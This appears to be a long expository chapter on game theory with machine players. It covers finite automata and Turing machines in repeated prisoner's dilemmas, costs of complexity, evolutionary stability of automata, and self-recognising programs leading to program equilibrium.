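A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the equilibrium works by requiring it to use its states for something else.

Rubinstein explains the idea with a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose whether to stop or continue. If both continue, they get 3 each. If one stops, the game ends, and that player gets 5 while the other gets 0. If both stop, they get 1 each. A player whose opponent never stops should therefore stop in round 100, which earns 2 more than continuing.

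In this example, the machines can also send messages, and each has 1,002 states. Each player picks one of 1,000 possible messages at random, and its machine sends that message in the first round. From then on, each machine must repeat the other's message every round, and if either fails to, the other stops the game. A machine needs a separate state for each message it can repeat, but it can reuse that state every round. A machine that can repeat all 1,000 messages therefore has only two states left, one for sending its own message and one for stopping the game.

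To repeat a message and also count to round 100, the machine would need a separate state for nearly every round. It would have to take these from the states it uses for about 100 of the other messages. The player would then have one chance in 1,000 of gaining 2 points, and about one chance in ten of losing nearly all of the 300 points available from continuing to the end.

In Neyman's construction, the machines send messages through their moves. A string of ten Cs and Ds can encode any of 1,024 messages, so the exchange takes up only a small part of a long game. If the exchange succeeds, the players cooperate for most of the remaining rounds; otherwise they defect. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the opening string "a password to heaven".

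The construction is ingenious but fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such patterns secure cooperation by using up the machine's memory, and that they collapse if there is any noise. A single mistaken move in the password can end cooperation for the rest of the game. Rubinstein finds it artificial to use moves as a code. He also doubts that limited memory explains why people cooperate in games with a known end, because he would expect them to cooperate even in short games they have plenty of time to analyse. He thinks people don't routinely reason backwards from the last round.

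Cooperation disappears once the machines are big enough. A machine with one state for every possible record of the opponent's moves can carry out any strategy. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states for four rounds and 2ᴺ − 1 for *N* rounds, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Neyman notes that when every player's cap on states grows exponentially with *N* at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are those of the ordinary game. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation is possible if at least one of the two players' caps grows more slowly than exponentially, provided both caps are at least as large as the number of rounds.

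A similar threshold exists in matching pennies, a game with no room for cooperation. A player with a 20-state machine can choose at random one of 2²⁰ lists of 20 moves, about a million, and repeat it throughout the game. An opponent who could identify the list would win every later round. Neyman reports a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath showing that, as the machines grow, the larger one gains almost nothing from its size unless it is exponentially larger. By contrast, Howard's fast programs had the text of the slower ones, so they needed only enough extra time to run that text to forecast the slower programs' moves.

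### Turing machines with few states

Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, limit the number of states in a Turing machine instead. This limit restricts memory less than it does for a finite automaton, because a Turing machine can also store information on its tape. A finite automaton needs a million states to count to a million, but a Turing machine can write the number in binary, which takes 20 digits, and subtract one after each round. It needs roughly 20 states to write the digits and a fixed number of others to subtract.

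A cap on states limits the length of a Turing machine's instructions rather than the amount it can remember. The cap has to be far below *N* to prevent the machine from counting to *N*. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson showed that such a cap can sustain approximate cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only under an extra assumption that Neyman's theorem for automata does not need.

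The same paper describes a later result by Lacôte (2005) that uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Cooperation is possible in finitely repeated games if and only if one player's strategy has a complexity substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

### When every state has a price

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed both the cap and the last round. His players want the highest long-run average payoff and, between two machines that earn the same average, prefer the one with fewer states. He imagined a tiny maintenance fee for every state, whether or not the machine uses it.

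Requiring the players to use finite automata makes little difference by itself. Almost everything that the folk theorem allows is still an equilibrium. The fee changes this, however small it is. Take two trigger machines:

1. Both machines cooperate forever, and neither player can get a higher average than 3.
2. Neither machine ever enters Punishment, so one player can remove that state and save the fee. The remaining one-state machine always cooperates and still gets 3.
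3. The other player can now switch to a machine that always defects, and gets 4 in every round.

Cooperation depended on the threat, but because the threat worked, neither player had any use for the state needed to carry it out. Two copies of TIT-FOR-TAT fail for the same reason.

Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein found in 1988 that cooperation can survive if the machines use their threats at the beginning. Rubinstein gives an example of a machine with two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only after the opponent also defects. It then cooperates until the opponent defects, which sends it back to Showoff. Two copies playing each other defect once and then cooperate, so each has a long-run average payoff of 3.

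Neither player can now drop a state without earning less. Against this machine, a machine that always defects alternates between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5. One that always cooperates gets 0, because its opponent never leaves Showoff. This result depends on the exact payoffs. At Howard's payoffs, constant defection would alternate between 1 and 3, averaging 2. That is as much as mutual cooperation earns, with one state fewer, so the machines would need a longer punishment to deter it.

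Another equilibrium has the players take turns. Each machine has a state called Take, in which it defects until the opponent cooperates, and one called Give, in which it cooperates once and then returns to Take. If one machine starts in Take and the other in Give, each player alternates between payoffs of 4 and 0, for an average of 2. Each machine keeps using both states, and if a player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the other keeps defecting.

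### Which equilibria remain?

Abreu and Rubinstein proved that when players prefer machines with fewer states, other things being equal, both machines in any equilibrium have the same number of states. A best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, so a player with the larger machine could switch to a smaller one without reducing their payoff.

They also proved that whenever one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other player must also make the same move in both. Suppose the players try to repeat this cycle:

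| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row** | C | C | C | D |
| **Column** | C | C | D | C |

Row needs only one cooperating state instead of three, because Column defects in the round before Row does. Row can stay in that state until Column defects, and then defect. This saves two states, so the original machines were not in equilibrium. Rubinstein compares Row to a paratrooper who has to jump just after a colleague and can watch the colleague instead of counting.

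In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must therefore either always make the same move as each other or always make opposite moves. If they alternated between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Column defects, Row would average 1.5 and Column 3.5. The folk theorem allows this outcome because both get more than 1, but no equilibrium with costly states produces it.

Rubinstein's original 1986 version is stricter, because the players may also change machines during the game. If both machines began in Showoff, the players no longer need that state after the first round, so they remove it and cooperation fails as before. Only constant defection and patterns of taking turns survive. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

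The results depend heavily on what counts as complexity. Rubinstein cites work by Banks and Sundaram (1990) in which players also try to reduce the number of transitions between states, which leaves only constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, instead gave players a preference for simple descriptions of their opponent's machine. In his model, the players either cooperate in every round or defect in every round, which rules out taking turns.

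Deducting points for each state a machine uses can even create cooperation if the game has a known end. In Rubinstein's 100-round stopping game without messages, a player gains 2 points by betraying the other and stopping in the last round, but needs 99 extra states to do it. If the deduction is at least 2/99 of a point per state, about 0.02, two machines that never stop are in equilibrium. In the infinite game, the deduction undermines cooperation because punishing a betrayal takes an extra state.

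### Who chooses the machine?

These models limit the machine that plays the game but not the player who selects it. That player has to find the best machine to use against the opponent's by comparing all the available ones. If the model penalizes extra states, the player also has to weigh payoffs against size, which Rubinstein admits is in some sense harder than finding a best strategy in the ordinary game. His 1986 paper explicitly leaves out the effort of working out the best rule. Nachbar and Zame point out that choosing an automaton may take a more powerful machine than playing it, which makes this objection to the models more precise.

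Rubinstein defends the arrangement by arguing that people often make complicated plans that allow for the limits of whoever will carry them out. A company, for instance, may spend months designing a short set of instructions for its sales staff. This is a good defence of the model as a description of delegation, but it means giving up the claim that the model describes a player whose reasoning is limited throughout.

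Another reply is that nobody has to choose the machine, because selection can favour machines that earn more, or earn the same with fewer states. Eliaz offers a similar evolutionary interpretation of his players' preference for simplicity.

Halpern and Pass penalize computation itself. Their players choose Turing machines, and the penalty can depend on the input as well as the machine. In one example, a player receives a long odd number and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if there is no penalty for computation, but with a penalty, giving up becomes the better choice once the number is long enough. Halpern and Pass also use their model to explain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the four-round game above, keeping track of the last round gains a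 player one point, so if the penalty for the extra memory is greater than that, the player does better by cooperating throughout.

In this more general model, an equilibrium may not exist. Halpern and Pass show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which randomising carries a larger payoff penalty than making a definite move. A player who randomises could do at least as well in the game with a single well-chosen move and avoid the extra penalty, but no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium.

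Their model does not fully answer the objection either. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that it penalises players for running a machine but not for working out which machine is best, which they assume players know from experience or analysis. They suggest adding a penalty for finding or switching to a new strategy, so that players keep a recommended machine unless the gain from a better one exceeds the penalty. Rubinstein had criticised Roy Radner's earlier approach of this kind because the same penalty has the same effect in a game of any length. A penalty high enough to stop a player from defecting in the last of 100 rounds also makes cooperation stable in a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is plainly better and requires no counting of rounds.

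### Hidden threats and readable ones

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, but finite automata can respond to a defection only in a later round. When the game has a known end, the automata cooperate because they don't have enough memory to follow the agreed pattern while also counting to the last round. This cooperation breaks down if they have enough extra memory, whereas two copies of MIRROR remain in equilibrium however powerful the alternative programs are.

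A penalty for complexity also affects the two kinds of player differently. A player with a trigger machine can remove the punishment state without the opponent noticing, because the machine's moves stay the same. If MIRROR's programmer removed the instruction to defect against strangers, the program would be shorter, but its text would no longer match the other MIRROR's. The other MIRROR would then defect, and the programmer would lose far more than the tiny penalty for the extra lines.

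## Do machine players reach equilibrium by reasoning or by selection?

A theorist who models players as machines still has to explain why two machines that meet should be in equilibrium with each other. Binmore distinguished two kinds of explanation, eductive and evolutive, and Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *The Evolution of Algorithmic Learning Rules*, describe both. In an eductive explanation, the players know the game and hold consistent beliefs about each other. They work out the solution before they play, and they make no mistakes. In an evolutive explanation, the game is too complicated for the players to solve in advance. They act, make mistakes, learn and imitate, and an equilibrium is a state in which this process comes to rest.

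An eductive machine contains a model of its opponent, perhaps the opponent's whole text, and reasons from it to compute a reply. An evolutive machine can be a fixed rule with no model of its opponent, such as a program that prints D, and it is common because machines like it have scored higher than others. Howard's MIRROR is evolutionarily stable even though it never computes what its opponent will do.

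### One game, two explanations

Anderlini uses a simple coordination game in which both players want to match and both prefer to match on *a*.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose *a*, and also for both to choose *b*. If player 2 plays *a* with probability *p*, player 1 gets 3*p* on average from *a* and 2(1 − *p*) from *b*, so *a* is better when *p* is above 2/5. Player 1 can't work out whether *p* is that high just from knowing that player 2 is rational, because a rational player 2 who expected player 1 to play *b* would also play *b*.

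An eductive theorist can add the principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for both, so that they play *a*, but this principle does not follow from the definition of a best response. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, anyone who predicts one particular equilibrium relies on some process that leads all the players to expect it. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that players may use information missing from the payoff table, such as the strategies' names or shared experiences.

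In the evolutive version, some machines in a large population always play *a* and the rest always play *b*. They meet at random, and the machines that earn more become more common. If 30% play *a* at the start, those machines earn 0.9 on average and the others earn 1.4, so *b* takes over. If more than 40% play *a* at the start, *a* takes over. Selection produces a definite outcome without any reasoning by the machines, but the outcome depends on the population's starting mix.

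The outcome of selection also depends on the size of the payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and a failed stag hunt 0. Stag hunting then spreads if more than half the population already does it. The encyclopedia gives another version with payoffs of 100, 99 and 1, and treats it as the same game because the hunters rank the outcomes in the same order. Hunters who follow the principle of choosing what is better for both still hunt the stag. Under selection, however, stag hunting spreads only if more than 98/99 of the population already does it.

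### Why the impossibility proof hurts one explanation more

In an eductive explanation, the players are in equilibrium because each has computed a best response to an opponent doing the same. Anderlini and Sabourian say such players are, in a way, as complex as the environment they play in. The proof that no machine can always choose a best response shows that a machine cannot be this complex when its environment contains other machines as powerful as itself.

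Selection can lead to equilibrium even when the machines aren't perfectly rational. A machine that always plays *b* in the coordination game computes nothing about its opponent, and it would get 0 against a machine that plays *a*. But in a population where *b* has taken over, playing *b* is a best response to every opponent it meets.

The eductive explanation, in which players reach equilibrium by reasoning, still works in restricted cases, such as Canning's solvable games with rational opponents. But in these cases the theorist has to specify which opponents the players will meet, even though the players were supposed to use rationality alone to work out what to expect.

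### Reasoning that has to stop

In the second part of *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore developed the constructive side of his criticism by asking what modelling rational players as machines involves. If two machines simulate each other, they may never finish, so a machine's designer has to cut the reasoning off somewhere and supply a move for that point.

The coordination game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a machine with depth 10 simulates its opponent at depth 9, which simulates the machine at depth 8, and so on down to depth 0, where a machine plays a default move. At every other depth, a machine plays the best response to the move it has just simulated. In this game the best response is the same move, so the default played at depth 0 is also played at every depth above it. Let machine A have the default *a* and machine B the default *b*, both with depth 10.

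| Meeting | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A meets A | a, a | 3, 3 |
| B meets B | b, b | 2, 2 |
| A meets B | a, b | 0, 0 |

When A meets B, A's chain of simulations ends with A at depth 0, so A predicts and plays *a*. B's chain ends with B at depth 0, so B plays *b*. Each has correctly simulated an opponent of depth 9, but the real opponent has depth 10. Giving both machines depth 11 only swaps their moves. If A has depth 10 and B has depth 9, they both play *a*. In Selten's theory, mistakes are random slips, whereas these mistakes follow from where the calculation stops.

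A designer must therefore choose a default and a depth, and the right choice depends on the other designer's. With the depth fixed at 10, the table for A and B has the same payoffs as the original coordination game, so choosing a machine is itself a game with the same two equilibria. A designer who tried to solve it by reasoning about the other designer would again have to stop reasoning at some point.

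In *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Linster calls the players who choose the machines "metaplayers". An evolutionary process can choose the machines instead. The machines may still reason, but selection determines where their reasoning stops and what they do then.

Binmore again argued that such a process was needed in the later paper to which Dekel replied. He wrote that "we need to be told something about the equilibrating process" (quoted by Dekel). He wanted to use models of machines to work out which equilibrium concepts suit which environments.

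### Selection among automata

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, applied selection to the machines that Rubinstein had studied. The automata play an infinitely repeated game and the long-run average payoff comes first. The number of states matters only as a tie-breaker. The paper appeared in a journal in 1992, and Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, sets out its stability condition. A common machine resists a rare mutant if one of the following is true:

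1. Against the common machine, the common machine earns more than the mutant does.
2. They earn the same against the common machine, but the common machine earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against its own copies.
3. They are equal in both comparisons, and the common machine has no more states than the mutant.

Binmore and Samuelson call a machine stable if it resists every mutant. Their definition keeps the two conditions in Maynard Smith and Price's and adds a third, about the machine's number of states.

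With Rubinstein's payoffs, mutant two-state trigger machines spread through a population of machines that always defect. Against a defector, a trigger machine gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is 1, the same as a defector's. Two trigger machines get 3 each in every round, while a defector playing a trigger machine gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round. But the trigger machine isn't stable either, because, as in Rubinstein's model, a mutant can drop the unused punishment state.

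Binmore and Samuelson proved that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can survive. In this prisoner's dilemma, that means cooperation in almost every round. The following argument covers a population with a single type of machine:

1. A stable machine uses all its states when it plays its own copy. Otherwise a mutant without the unused state would play in the same way with fewer states.
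2. Suppose the machine averages less than 3 against its copies. Consider a mutant that makes the opposite move in the first round.
3. If its opponent is an ordinary machine, the unusual move puts that machine into some state. Two ordinary machines also reach this state when they play each other, and they always reach it together. From then on, the mutant does what an ordinary machine in that state would do. Both get the usual long-run average, so the unusual opening costs the mutant nothing.
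4. If its opponent also opened with the unusual move, it must be another mutant. The two then cooperate for ever and average 3.

The mutants do as well against the ordinary machines as those machines do against each other, and they do better among themselves, so an inefficient population cannot be stable. An ordinary machine could have resisted them with a state that punished unusual openings, but the preference for fewer states eliminates any punishment state that goes unused.

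Rubinstein's machine with the states Showoff and Cooperative passes the test. No opponent averages more than 3 against it, and machines with one state average less. Any mutant that averages 3 against it must eventually cooperate with it permanently, so Rubinstein's machine also averages 3. Such a mutant needs at least two states and can't average more than 3 against copies of itself.

Binmore and Samuelson also extended their result to mixed populations, in which different machines may depend on each other, as Howard's P and Q do.

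### Cooperation or defection?

Volij reached the opposite conclusion from the same game. He applied the standard definition of evolutionary stability and counted a machine's number of states as part of its payoff from each match. The trigger machine then cannot invade a population of defectors. It earns the same average payoff against defectors as they earn against each other, but its extra state counts against it, and this rules out invasion however well the mutants do among themselves. Volij proved that the machine that always defects is the only evolutionarily stable one.

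Every machine with two or more states fails because of a mutant that ignores its opponent. This mutant has the same number of states and plays the moves that two ordinary machines would make against each other. It earns the same as they do, so selection doesn't remove it. But it cannot punish anyone, so a one-state machine that always defects earns at least as much against it.

The disagreement is about which matters more, the penalty for each state in a machine or the share of mutants in the population, when both are small. Suppose each state lowers a machine's payoff by *c* per round, and trigger machines make up a share *e* of a population of defectors. A trigger machine earns 1 + 2*e* − 2*c* on average and a defector earns 1 − *c*, so the trigger machines spread if 2*e* is greater than *c*. With a penalty of 0.01, they need to be more than 0.5% of the population. Binmore and Samuelson's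 condition treats the penalty as negligible compared with even the smallest group of mutants, while Volij's treats the group as negligible compared with the penalty. The idea of selection does not favour either assumption.

Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, made one change to the model, giving states a definite cost instead of using the number of states only to break ties. A folk theorem then replaced the unique outcome. According to Volij, Cooper showed that almost any average between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation can be stable in a weaker sense if the cost is small. Cooper attributed the different result to the cost, while Volij attributes it to the definition of stability.

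Volij also studied an explicit process in which each member of a population, in every period, samples the machines that others used in the previous period and switches to a best response to that sample. If several machines are equally good, the player picks one at random. When the number of states is capped, everyone in the population ends up using the constant defector with probability one.

### A secret handshake

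In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson described a simpler way for mutants to escape from a bad equilibrium. In this method, which he called a secret handshake, the mutants carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoffs, and they treat opponents who have it differently from those who don't.

Suppose everyone in the coordination game plays *b* and gets 2. A mutant with the signal plays *a* against opponents that also have it and *b* against the rest. If mutants make up a share *e* of the population, they earn 2(1 − *e*) + 3*e* = 2 + *e* on average, while the others still earn 2, so the mutants spread however few they are. Without a signal, machines playing *a* would have needed more than 40% of the population to spread. A machine that imitates the signal but plays *b* gains nothing, because it gets 0 when mutants play *a* against it.

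In a single prisoner's dilemma, the handshake sustains cooperation only for a while. Like MIRROR, mutants that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else spread among defectors. But their signal is not their own text, so a later mutant can give the signal and still defect. That mutant then takes over, just as the defectors with green beards do.

Robson thought his argument made the evolution of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma seem "ultimately inevitable". The mutants that overturn inefficient populations in Binmore and Samuelson's model also use a handshake, an unusual first move that identifies them to each other.

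"Inevitable" is too strong if the ordinary players can vary in how they respond to a signal they have never seen. Suppose a tenth of the ordinary players in the coordination game would answer it with *a*. This does not lower their payoff as long as nobody uses the signal, so selection does not remove them. The first mutants would play *b* against every ordinary player and average only 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. They would have to make up about a sixth of the population to do better than the ordinary players.

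### Time, repetition and the right mutants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, people initially hoped that evolutionary models might solve the problem of choosing among equilibria. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium*, turned to them to answer the more basic question of when it is reasonable to assume that people are in equilibrium at all.

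Selection can explain an equilibrium only if the players have a history. Two strangers who meet once to play an unfamiliar game have none, and if the payoffs keep changing, machines that did well before may no longer do so.

Selection does not always converge either. When a population of matchers plays matching pennies against a population of mismatchers, their strategies can cycle. If most mismatchers show Head, Head spreads among the matchers. Tail then does better for the mismatchers and spreads among them, the matchers switch to Tail, and the mismatchers return to Head. In a review of models without random disturbances, Anderlini and Sabourian found general proofs of convergence only for games that players could also solve by deleting dominated strategies. Huttegger and Zollman (2010) add that populations can be important in evolution without being evolutionarily stable, so a list of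 the stable ones may leave out much of what happens.

Dekel raised several of these problems in his reply to Binmore. The predictions of evolutionary models can depend on whether time runs in steps or continuously, and on what form mutations take. He asked what would count as a mutation in an economy, and how anyone could tell which kind a real market has.

Dekel also objected to combining evolution with a game that never ends, as Binmore and Samuelson do. People may think of a very long game as if it were infinite, but they reproduce according to the payoffs they actually receive, and they cannot do so after an infinite game. The objection matters because Binmore and Samuelson's mutants depend on an opening move that doesn't reduce their long-run payoff. In a game of 100 rounds, a trigger machine gets 99 points against a defector, while another defector would get 100. Against a trigger machine,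 another trigger machine gets 300 and a defector gets 103. The trigger machines then spread only if they start with more than 1/198 of the population, or about 0.5%, even if there is no penalty for having more states. Dekel suggested studying overlapping generations instead.

Biologists had run into a similar difficulty. Dekel quotes Richard Dawkins, who worried that common sense could now rule out almost no theories. For example, an animal that stands on its head instead of running from a lion might be showing off to a female, or even to the lion. Dawkins thought only natural selection could settle which of these theories were right. Dekel replies that economists have far fewer natural experiments than biologists do, so they should not give up intuition.

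### What reasoners need to share

Some defenders of the eductive approach accept that rationality alone is not enough, and ask which further assumptions are needed. One candidate, found in Sugden's survey of rational choice, is Immanuel Kant's idea that a rational person acts on a principle they could want everyone to follow. Two players who choose the rule they would most like both to follow will play *a* in the coordination game. But, as Sugden explains, the same reasoning leads them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A theorist who adopts this premise to choose between equilibria will therefore also recommend cooperation in that game, where it is never a best response.

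Dekel defended the Bayesian approach, in which players assign probabilities to whatever they are uncertain about and maximise their expected payoffs. Binmore had objected that it leaves no room for conscious choice, because a complete description of the world already includes what each player will do. Dekel answered that each player can have a separate list of possible worlds, which describe everything except that player's own choice. Players can then choose freely, but the usual assumption that they all start from the same probabilities no longer holds. This answers Binmore's objection, but both *a* and *b* remain possible in the coordination game.

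Dekel agreed that theorists who assumed only rationality had made little progress with multiple equilibria. His best example of an assumption that helps came from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who assumed that players are slightly unsure about the game. When each player has two moves, and the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the players choose the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose move has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. In Anderlini's game, *a* averages 1.5 and *b* averages 1, so the players choose *a*. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 100, 99 and 1, hunting the stag averages 50.5 and hunting a hare averages 99, so they hunt hares. Selection also leads to hunting hares from most starting points.

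Even here, Dekel doubted that the uncertainty in the model corresponds to anything in real situations. But he had the same doubt about evolutionary models, and predicted that arguments about which beliefs are reasonable would give way to arguments about which dynamics are reasonable. The dispute over automata supports this prediction, since whether cooperation or defection wins depends on whether a theorist compares payoffs or states first. Binmore had imagined a set of models, one for each kind of environment, while Dekel wanted many such sets, including some based on learning, psychology and communication.

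Livet (1998), in *Jeux évolutionnaires et paradoxe de l'induction rétrograde*, made a more specific defence, arguing that backward induction no longer seems paradoxical if players can revise their assumptions during the game. He saw evolutionary game theory mainly as a way to simulate how interactions develop in populations, not as a replacement for an account of reasoning. Allowing revision addresses Binmore's complaint about unexpected moves, but players in the coordination game move only once, so they have no chance to revise their assumptions.

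### Reasoners that make mistakes

Anderlini's machines do reach the better equilibrium in a game played once, if they exchange messages and can make mistakes. Each player is a Turing machine that sends the other a whole number, receives one and then plays *a* or *b*. Messages alone are not enough, because two machines that ignore them and play *b* are still in equilibrium.

Anderlini therefore adds a small probability that a player uses a different machine from the one intended. A computable rule gives the probability of each possible mistake, and the mistakes must cover a sufficiently wide range of machines. He proves that there is then always a message whose sender is likely enough to play *a* that the receiver's best response is also *a*. A player can send this message, play *a* and get almost 3. Any equilibrium must give a player at least that much, so as mistakes become rarer, only the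 equilibrium in which both players get 3 remains.

The proof depends on the limits of machines, because if the mistakes could follow any pattern, every message might come mainly from machines that play *b*. Anderlini supplies a premise that pure reasoning lacked, but the players still need to know how likely each mistake is.

### Reasoners in an evolving population

Anderlini and Sabourian include reasoning in the evolutionary process. In most evolutionary models, a type always makes the same move, but in theirs, types are programs that can respond to the date or to past events. New programs appear over time and old ones may die out. A machine can compute everything that happens in the population.

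For any such system, they prove that some "smart machine" always grows at least as fast as every other type in its population. It behaves as if it simulated the whole system, including the growth of every type, and chose the move that would make it grow fastest. A different system may need a different smart machine, whereas Binmore's perfectly rational machine has to work in all of them.

Once a smart machine has appeared, its share of the population never falls. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, it must approach a limit, and Anderlini and Sabourian use this to show that the shares of all the types converge. The result holds for any number of players and any finite set of moves. It holds even if types that earn less grow faster, because the smart machine maximises growth, not payoffs. If higher payoffs do lead to faster growth and small changes in the population have small effects, the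 moves also come arbitrarily close to Nash equilibria.

The theorem assumes that the right smart machine eventually appears. Anderlini and Sabourian compare this assumption with Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth, which required players to give some probability to the opponent's real strategy. In another version of their theorem, the population eventually receives a set of potentially smart machines. That version covers systems for which someone could prove that a given set of Turing machines computes the system's behaviour.

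Even then, the outcome may keep changing after the mix of machines in the population has stabilised, because a program can base its move on the date. In the coordination game, every machine could play *a* on even days and *b* on odd days forever.

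## How close did this work come to program equilibrium?

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs that can read one another. Two copies of MIRROR already fit this description in 1988, but Howard judged the program by its tournament score and evolutionary stability. He did not describe two copies as a Nash equilibrium, and he had no result for other games. Rubinstein supplied both the equilibrium description and a result for other games in 1998, in about a page of text and an exercise.

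### Rubinstein's machine game

Rubinstein begins with three reasons a player might give for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma:

1. I cooperate exactly when my opponent does.
2. I cooperate because my opponent would defect if I didn't.
3. I cooperate exactly when my opponent is like me.

The first is not a procedure, because two players who both follow it could equally well cooperate or defect. The second requires each player to know how the other's intentions depend on their own action. The third avoids these problems because a self-recognising program can carry it out.

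He then defines a *machine game* for any two-player game. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which receives a description of the opposing machine and prints an action. Earlier in the chapter, he showed that in some games no machine always prints a best response to the opponent's action. That does not matter here, because a machine only has to be a good choice against the one machine the other player has chosen.

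Rubinstein calls an outcome *enforceable* if each player has a punishing action that prevents the other from getting more than the outcome gives them. In other words, both players get at least their minimax payoffs, calculated without randomisation. He states that every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game, but leaves the proof as an exercise in which the reader has to find the two machines it needs.

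### Two machines that recognise each other

Each machine should play its agreed action against one particular partner and its punishing action against every other machine. The partner need not be a copy, because the two players may have different agreed actions. But the machines cannot simply store each other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other.

The solution is to write one text that covers both players and give each machine a different label. In the notation of the short self-recognising program, machine 1 is:

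```
role = 1
t = "…"
partner = "role = " + (3 − role) + newline + "t = " + quote(t) + newline + t
if opponent == partner then play agreed[role] else play punish[role]
```

The dots stand for the text of the last two lines. In agreed[role] and punish[role], agreed and punish are short lists of actions, written out in the last line, and the machine takes the entry for its own role. Machine 2 is identical except that its first line is role = 2.

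When machine 1 runs, 3 − role is 2, so it builds the line "role = 2", adds the line that defines *t*, and then adds *t* itself. The result is machine 2's complete text. Machine 2 builds machine 1's text in the same way. Each machine stores *t* only once, and the two texts have the same length. Howard's P and Q, which recognise each other but not themselves, can use the same method.

### The proof

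Suppose the players submit machines 1 and 2. Each recognises the other, so they play the agreed actions.

If player 1 switches to any other machine, the new machine's text differs from machine 1's, so machine 2 plays its punishing action. Player 1 then gets no more than before, whatever action the new machine produces, because the outcome is enforceable. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two machines are in equilibrium.

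A new machine might also run forever. Rubinstein's rules then assign player 1 a default action, but the argument already covers that action.

The converse is false in his game, and he does not claim it. Matching pennies has no enforceable outcome, because each player's minimax payoff without randomisation is 1 and one player always gets −1. But it can still have an equilibrium. Suppose player 1's default is Head, player 2's is Tail, and player 2 submits a contrarian machine, which runs its opponent and shows the other side, treating an invalid output as Head. If player 1's machine stops, the coins differ. If it runs forever, so does the contrarian, and the coins still differ because the defaults do. Player 1 loses a dollar with any machine, and player 2 cannot win more than a dollar, so the machines are in equilibrium.

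### A symmetric game and an asymmetric one

In the prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs, each player can hold the other to 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players 2 and mutual defection gives both 1, so both outcomes are enforceable. The other two outcomes are not, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0. To support mutual cooperation, each machine cooperates with its partner and defects against any other machine. Both players have the same instructions, so the labels are unnecessary and a single self-recognising program is enough.

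Rubinstein's chapter also contains an asymmetric game, though he uses it for a different purpose:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

Player 2 gets one unit more from *a* than from *b*, whatever player 1 does. A rational player 2 therefore plays *a*, and player 1's best response is also *a*. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, and its payoffs are (2, 1).

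In the machine game, they can also end up at *b*, *b*, with payoffs of 1 and 2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1 by playing *b*, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 1 by playing *a*. The machines then work as follows:

| | Against its partner | Against any other machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1** | b | a |
| **Machine 2** | b | b |

Machine 2 always plays *b*, so player 1 can get at most 1 against it. If player 2 switches to a machine that plays *a*, machine 1 also plays *a*, and player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Player 2 therefore keeps playing *b*, even though it is a dominated move.

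The punishment would help player 1, raising their payoff from 1 to 2. But player 1 cannot bring this about alone, because machine 2 plays *b* regardless. Player 1 is worse off than in the ordinary equilibrium, even though only player 1's machine needs to read its opponent.

### What Tennenholtz added

Tennenholtz was thinking of software that acts for people on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid in eBay auctions. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Each does best by refusing while the other allows it, but both do better if both allow it than if both refuse, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

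His definition covers any number of players. A list of programs, one for each player, is a program equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program. His first theorem is that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. His second, a folk theorem, is that in every game with finitely many players and actions, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them on average by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising. They are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff, with randomisation allowed.

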